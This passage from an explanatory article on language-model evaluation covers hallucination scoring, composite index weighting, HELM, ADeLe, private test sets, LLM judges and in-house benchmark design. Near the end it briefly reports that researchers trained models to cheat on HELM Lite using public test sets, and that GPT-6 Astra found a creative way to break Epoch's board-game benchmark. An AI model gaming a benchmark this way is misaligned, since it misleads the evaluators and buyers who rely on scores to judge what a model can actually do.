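The index's scoring is also partly arbitrary, because it deducts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could deduct half a point instead. Under that rule, the scores at launch would have been about 14 for GPT-5 and about 5 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, which reverses their order.

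Buyers can score a model as its accuracy minus k times its share of wrong answers, where k is a penalty they set to suit their own work. By the estimates above, Carbon would score 59 − 5k and Claude Opus 5.5 would score 65 − 17k, so Opus 5.5 comes out ahead only if k is less than about 0.5. A penalty that low might suit someone who drafts quiz questions for an editor to check. A pharmacist who looks up doses would want a much larger k. At k = 9, Carbon would score 14 and Opus 5.5 would score −88, so using no model would be better than relying on Opus 5.5's memory.

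The test is also limited because its questions are all in English and many of its sources come from the US, the UK and other English-speaking countries. GPT-5 wrote and filtered the original questions, so their wording could favour OpenAI's models, although GPT-5 itself scored below zero.

### How web search changes the picture

AA-Omniscience measures what a model remembers. Many chatbots can look facts up, and a buyer could object that those chatbots don't need a good memory.

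Search fixes many errors of recall, but if the model decides when to search, its hallucination rate may matter more than it did without search. Suppose a model searches only when it would otherwise have abstained or given a partial answer, and finds the right answer 90% of the time. Carbon would search on about 37% of the questions and raise its share of correct answers from 59% to about 92%. Claude Opus 5.5 would search on only about 17% and rise from 65% to about 81%, because it would answer most of the questions it gets wrong from memory, without checking. Real models don't follow such a simple rule, but the example shows how a cautious model with less knowledge could overtake a more knowledgeable one.

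Jackson and colleagues similarly suggest that a small model such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, which has little knowledge but readily abstains, may work well in a system that passes difficult questions to other tools.

A model still needs some knowledge to search well. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about an "MCP", which in context means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to software. A model that doesn't know the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and base its answer on irrelevant pages.

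A company can avoid relying on the model's judgement by making it search before every answer. This takes longer and costs more money, and it makes the model's memory much less important. The main risk is then that the model misreports the pages it found. AA-Omniscience doesn't test this, so the company would learn more from a test such as FACTS Grounding, or from checking a sample of answers against the pages the model retrieved.

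## How evaluation suites combine tests into one number

A buyer who cares about long documents, instruction following and hallucination could look up a separate test for each. Most people want something quicker, so testers gather benchmarks into an evaluation suite meant to cover several abilities. They can report the results as a composite index, which combines all the scores into one number, or as an ability profile, which keeps a separate number for each ability.

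Raschka's (2026) online gallery of model designs gives both a total and category scores for Mistral Large 4. In early November, the model's total on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index was 26.0, and it scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions. The total is close to the average of the four, but it is a poor guide for someone who wants the model for office work or physics, because it is far below the knowledge work score and twice the science score.

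### HELM

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) introduced HELM, an early attempt to test models on many tasks and in many ways at once. HELM began with 16 core scenarios, each a combination of a task, a subject area and a language. It used seven kinds of metric, including accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy), bias, toxicity and efficiency.

Sixteen scenarios and seven metrics make 112 combinations, of which HELM's developers measured 98. They listed the combinations in advance, so readers can see which 14 are missing. This partly answers Raji and colleagues' objection that no benchmark can cover everything, although HELM doesn't cover everything either.

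*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) introduced HELM as a "living benchmark" whose contents were expected to change. HELM has since become a family of suites. *VHELM* (2024) applies the same approach to models that take images as well as text, and HELM Long Context covers long inputs. HELM Lite includes MMLU, GSM8K, medical and legal questions, translation and questions about stories. It has ten scenarios, compared with 42 in the full suite, and needs much less computing.

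### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a composite index, and its makers have revised it often. The version history that Artificial Analysis publishes includes these changes:

| Date | Version | Removed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 2.1 and 2.2 | MATH-500, AIME 2024 | IFBench, AA-LCR, AIME 2025 |
| January 2026 | 4.0 | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | AA-Omniscience, GDPval-AA, CritPt |
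| June 2026 | 4.1 | IFBench | newer versions of three tests |
| September 2026 | 4.2 | GPQA Diamond | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf |
| September 2026 | 4.3 | τ³-Banking | AutomationBench-AA |
| October 2026 | 5.0 | AA-LCR, GDPval-AA, SciCode, Humanity's Last Exam | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond |

Artificial Analysis kept IFBench in its index for ten months and AA-LCR for fourteen. Both were the kind of test that critics of MMLU and GPQA had asked for, but the firm dropped them within a year of dropping MMLU-Pro. In June, it explained that IFBench had saturated. The index still has separate tests for hallucination and work with long documents, but it no longer has one for instruction following.

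CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, shows how briefly a hard test can stay hard. VentureBeat reported in January that GPT-5.2 had the top score, 11.5%. By October, the firm that compiles the index was using a revised version with 70 problems. Seven frontier models had solved 30 of them in all five attempts, and the firm left those 30 out of the index.

The current version, 5.0.1, has nine tests in four equally weighted categories:

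| Category | Test | What the model does | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | produces documents for long office projects | 91 | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | operates business software | 657 | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | answers questions about long PDFs | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | changes real open-source software | 132 | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | completes technical tasks in a terminal | 66 | 10% |
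| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | carries out research tasks in a terminal | 70 | 15% |
| | CritPt (hard subset) | solves research-level physics problems | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | recalls facts | 3,000 | 10% for accuracy, 5% for not hallucinating |
| | HLE-Diamond | answers very hard academic questions | 1,000 | 10% |

GDP.pdf and AA-LCR together made up 15% of the index in September. GDP.pdf is now the only test aimed at long documents, and its weight is 5%. AA-Briefcase also requires a model to find information in large collections of files.

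Instruction following is now tested only as part of other tasks. AutomationBench-AA gives no credit to a model that breaks a rule, and FrontierCode gives none to a software change that fails an essential requirement. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* lists instruction following among the abilities that FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science test. These tasks resemble real work more closely than IFBench does, but their scores are harder to interpret, because a model with a low FrontierCode score might ignore instructions or might write bad code.

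Frequent revision also makes old and new scores incomparable. According to VentureBeat, the best models scored 73 before the January revision and 50 or below after it. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 in August, when Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it first. Linford (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Tops an AI Ranking With 60% Hidden Tests* that Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on version 5 in October with 59. The lower score doesn't mean the newer model is worse. Globaia, a website that charted the index over time, stopped using it in November because version 5 covered only the newest models. Of the models in Raschka's gallery, 87 had pages on Artificial Analysis's site in early November, but only 15 had a version 5 total.

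A tester has to choose between an index that stays comparable over the years and one that still separates the best models. Tests that separate the best models are hard to find. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." Hill-climbing here means working to raise a score. Developers have a much clearer method for doing that than testers have for creating a meaningful benchmark.

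### How weights decide a ranking

A weighted index multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. The gap between two models is therefore

gap = Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight of test i, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the two models' scores on it. These scores are invented:

| | Knowledge | Long documents | Instructions | Not hallucinating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 40 | 70 | 41 |
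| Model B | 93 | 55 | 65 | 89 |
| Difference (A − B) | +2 | −15 | +5 | −48 |

Someone who looks only at knowledge would choose model A. With equal weights, B leads by 75.5 to 61.5. If knowledge has weight w and the other three abilities share the rest equally, A's lead is

2w − 58(1 − w)/3

This is positive only if w is greater than 58/64, or about 91%.

Model A still suits some buyers. Suppose a company wants a model to reformat short product descriptions and has an editor check every fact. The company might put 70% of the weight on instructions, 30% on knowledge and none on the other two abilities. Model A would then lead by about four points.

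A test's influence also depends on how much models' scores on it differ. GPQA had a weight of 6% in June, but a spread of 3.4 points among leading models would move the index by only 0.2 points. Avoiding hallucination has a weight of 5%, and Gemini 4 Carbon's 39-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 on it adds about two points to Carbon's lead on the index. Carbon leads Opus 5.5 by only one point overall. If the firm moved that 5% to factual accuracy, on which Opus 5.5 scores about six points higher, Opus 5.5 would lead by roughly one point.

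Testers also have to put different kinds of results on one scale, which can matter as much as the weights. AA-Briefcase produces Elo ratings, which depend on how often a model's work beats other models' work. The firm converts them with

score = (Elo − 500) / 2000

and limits the result to between 0 and 1. When Artificial Analysis introduced the test to the index in September, GPT-6 Astra was about 85 Elo points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Under this formula, that lead adds 4.25 points to its AA-Briefcase score and 0.64 points to the index. If the firm divided by 1,000 instead of 2,000, the same lead would count twice as much, although the published weight would still be 15%.

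VentureBeat reports that Artificial Analysis put the 95% confidence interval for version 4.0 at less than ±1%, based on more than ten repeat runs with some models. But repeat runs don't measure how much the score depends on which tasks were chosen, which matters more when a test has only 40 or 70 tasks.

The errors from the separate tests combine as

SE² = Σ wᵢ²SEᵢ²

and the standard error of a score on n tasks is at most 50/√n points. For version 5.0.1, this gives up to about 1.5 index points, even without AA-Briefcase. Pairing the models' results task by task would reduce the error in a comparison between them, but a one-point lead is still weak evidence that one model is better.

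By the same formula, an index has a smaller standard error than any single small test. Terminal-Bench-Science alone could have a standard error of six points, about four times that of the index. A developer also has to train for nine tests instead of one to raise the index substantially.

### Indices for particular occupations

Artificial Analysis also publishes six indices for particular fields. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* gives these weights, in percent:

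| | Finance | Strategy and operations | Legal | Healthcare | Engineering | Economics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the field | 25 | 25 | 30 | 25 | 30 | 30 |
| Office projects | 30 | 30 | 25 | 25 | 15 | 30 |
| Business software | 10 | 35 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning | 15 | 0 | 15 | 10 | 20 | 25 |
| Long documents | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Not hallucinating | 15 | 5 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
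| Science and coding tests | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35 | 0 |

These are a better starting point than the general index for someone in one of the six fields. A hospital, for instance, gets a result that includes questions about medical records and excludes software development.

Artificial Analysis says it sets the weights by how often each ability appears in a field's real tasks, using a classification like O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. However, an earlier version of the method gave avoiding hallucinations a weight of 5% in finance, 10% in law and zero in strategy and operations. Accountants' work can't have changed much between the two versions, so the new weights must partly reflect the firm's judgement. The change matters because, with a 39-point gap between Carbon and Opus 5.5, ten more percentage points of weight would give Carbon about four extra points on the finance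 index.

Frequency is also a poor guide to how much harm an error can do. An engineer may rarely ask a model for the maximum load on a beam, but an invented answer could bring down a building. The engineering index gives no weight to avoiding hallucination.

Some of the tests are only loosely related to the work the indexes cover. HLE-Diamond, a set of hard academic questions, represents valuation in the finance index, statutory interpretation in the legal index and clinical reasoning in the healthcare index. The legal index leaves out the test of legal work that the firm runs with Harvey.

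### ADeLe

ADeLe (AI evaluation with Demand Levels) produces a profile of a model instead of a total score, and uses that profile to predict which new tasks the model will get right. The ADeLe Team describes the method in an essay that accompanies its 2026 paper in *Nature*.

The team first defined 18 abilities, including reasoning, attention, comprehension and knowledge of various sciences. For each ability, experts helped write a scale for how much of it a task requires. One scale, called Volume, measures how long the task would take a person. A question about a child's dose of medicine might rate high on medical knowledge, lower on arithmetic and very low on Volume.

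The team rated many benchmark questions on all 18 scales, then plotted how often each model succeeded at each level of demand. A model's success rate tends to fall as the demand rises, and the point where it falls indicates the model's level on that ability. The method predicts the result on a new question by comparing the question's demands with the model's levels.

The team tested 15 models and measured the predictions by AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen question the model got right above a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ordering 1. For new questions from tasks the method had already seen, scores ranged from 0.775 to 0.882. For tasks it had not seen, they ranged from 0.732 to 0.851, and the average was only about 0.03 lower. Predictions for GPT-4o were the most accurate in both cases.

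Those results suggest that the profiles help predict how models perform on tests other than the ones used to build them. A company could use such predictions to decide which requests to send to a cheap model and which to a person. But a good AUROC shows only that the method ranks questions well by how likely one model is to answer them correctly. The predicted probabilities could still be inaccurate, and the method might not be able to pick the better of two models with similar abilities.

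The team also used the ratings to compare the abilities each of 14 benchmarks tested with those its developers claimed it tested. MMLU-Pro scored 17%, apparently because the two lists named six abilities in total and shared only one. Nine benchmarks, including the SAT and LSAT, scored 0%. This standard is strict, since a benchmark also loses credit for testing an ability its developers didn't mention.

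ADeLe's developers prefer to define abilities in advance because statistical methods can find only abilities on which the tested models differ. If every model writes good English, an analysis of their scores will not reveal writing as a separate ability. Similarly, they criticise the ECI because its scale depends on which models and benchmarks are in the collection, and because it has only one dimension.

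Their results are dated, though. The 15 models range from Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1, and the team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since. The same accuracy may not hold for a model that spends a day working with files and software.

### What each suite covers

The table compares five suites on the abilities discussed so far. The Epoch AI row covers the five tests for which Epoch AI publishes task definitions. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes the contents of HELM Lite.

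| Suite | Result | Knowledge and reasoning | Long documents | Instruction following | Hallucination | Agentic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index 5.0.1 | one number | AA-Omniscience, HLE-Diamond, CritPt | GDP.pdf | within other tasks | AA-Omniscience | five tests |
| Artificial Analysis healthcare index | one number | AA-Omniscience, HLE-Diamond | MLCR-AA | within other tasks | AA-Omniscience | AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA |
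| Epoch AI's published tests | separate scores | GPQA Diamond, three mathematics tests | none | none | none | SWE-bench Verified |
| HELM Lite | separate scores | MMLU, mathematics, medicine, law and others | none (separate suite) | none | none | none |
| ADeLe 1.0 | profile of 18 abilities | several scales | attention, in part | no separate scale | metacognition, in part | none |

None of the five gives a separate score for instruction following, so a buyer who needs one has to look up the model's score on a test such as IFBench.

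### Held-out questions

*Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* describes how its researchers trained models to cheat on HELM Lite, using the test set from each of the benchmark's ten scenarios. Anyone can do this when the questions and answers are public. A held-out test set prevents this direct form of cheating.

Artificial Analysis has steadily increased the share of private tests in its index. The share doubled from 20% in June to 40% in September, and Linford reports that the October version raised it to 60%. That matches the combined weight of AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, FrontierCode, CritPt and AA-Omniscience.

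Keeping questions private only partly protects a benchmark. To test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, a tester has to send the questions there and trust the developer not to keep and use them. Developers can also train on similar public tasks. The few private benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined were about as saturated as the public ones.

Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Outsiders found the wrong answers in MMLU because they could read it. With a private test, the public has to rely on the tester's own checks or on an auditor with access.

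### Judges, software and cost

Language models now grade much of the index. In AA-Briefcase, the firm divides the checks among a panel of three judges, with one judge deciding each check. FrontierCode, GDP.pdf, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, which together carry 45% of the index's weight, each use a single OpenAI model as the judge. Favouritism can affect grades less when the judge compares a short answer with a key, as in AA-Omniscience, than when it decides whether a software change is good enough.

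The firm replaced three of its judges in August. Scores rose slightly and the overall ranking stayed largely the same, which is reassuring for the affected tests. Other differences in how testers run a benchmark can still make scores incomparable. For example, Surge AI and Artificial Analysis use the same 100 GDP.pdf tasks, but they use different judges and give the model the document in different ways, and the firm warns against comparing their results.

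The software that lets a model use tools, called a scaffold, can matter more than the judge. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Testing models with the same scaffold makes the comparison fairer, but a company that will use a developer's own coding product needs results from that product.

Realistic tests are also expensive, which probably helps explain why they have so few tasks. The three tests with 70 tasks or fewer make up 35% of the index. In June, the average cost per index task ranged from $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to $3.25 for Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.5 scored one point below Claude Opus 4.8 but cost $0.99 per task instead of $1.78. The index doesn't include price, so buyers have to consider it separately.

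### Epoch's benchmark reviews

New tests can have faults too. In October, Epoch AI began reviewing benchmarks to give people a consistent source of information about their quality. Later that month, Mantell and Stewart reported that a new set of reviews had graded one benchmark Verified and three Flawed. Four others couldn't be graded because too little about them had been disclosed.

A benchmark graded "Flawed" can still tell a strong model from a weak one, even with some bad questions. But the results suggest that a newer test isn't necessarily better than GPQA, which researchers have examined for three years. Epoch's own tests have had problems too. Stewart (2026) reports in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break EBR-bench, Epoch's board-game benchmark.

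Software can help reviewers decide which questions to check. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* presents a statistical method for flagging flawed questions. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the questions it flagged had real flaws, according to Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*. That figure doesn't show how many flawed questions the method missed.

### Building a test from one's own work

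A buyer can avoid many of these problems by testing models on past work. For example, an insurer that wants a model to draft claims decisions could test it on past claims. Bean and colleagues' recommendations for valid benchmarks are a useful checklist for such a test. They recommend defining what the test should measure, measuring only that, choosing representative tasks, preparing for contamination, comparing models statistically and analysing the errors.

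The insurer should first decide what counts as a good draft. It might require the right decision, a quote from the relevant clause, no invented facts and fewer than 300 words. It should write these criteria down before anyone sees the models' answers, so that an impressive draft can't change the standard.

The insurer should then choose claims at random from the past year's files, because staff who pick from memory tend to choose unusual ones. Some claims should lack a necessary document, so that the right response is to ask for it. The insurer should also remove customers' personal details and keep the set private.

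Each model should get the same files, search tools and instructions it would have in actual use. In Epoch AI's test of its own work, each model had about as much context as a new employee, its own workspace and one attempt at each task. The insurer's graders shouldn't know which model wrote which draft. They should record decisions, quotations, invented facts and length separately, which gives the insurer a small ability profile. It can then weight the scores by what each kind of mistake would cost.

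The number of tasks depends on how small a difference the insurer needs to detect. Suppose each draft passes or fails, and d is the share of claims on which one model passes and the other fails. The standard error of the difference between their pass rates is about √(d/n). To have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference, the true difference δ must be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

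n ≈ 8d / δ²

If the models differ on 30% of claims, the insurer would need about this many:

| True difference in pass rate | Claims needed |
|---|---|
| 30 points | 27 |
| 20 points | 60 |
| 10 points | 240 |
| 5 points | 960 |

About 60 tasks are therefore enough to find a large difference between two models, but not a small one. Detailed scores can need fewer tasks than pass-or-fail grades. Epoch used 11 tasks, each with many requirements. With that many tasks, a lead of about 13 points would be statistically significant if the gap between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points.

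Detecting rare but serious errors requires more tasks. If a model produces n drafts with no invented facts, the true share of drafts containing one could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 60 clean drafts, the rate could still be 5%. To rule out a rate above 1%, the insurer would need about 300 clean drafts.
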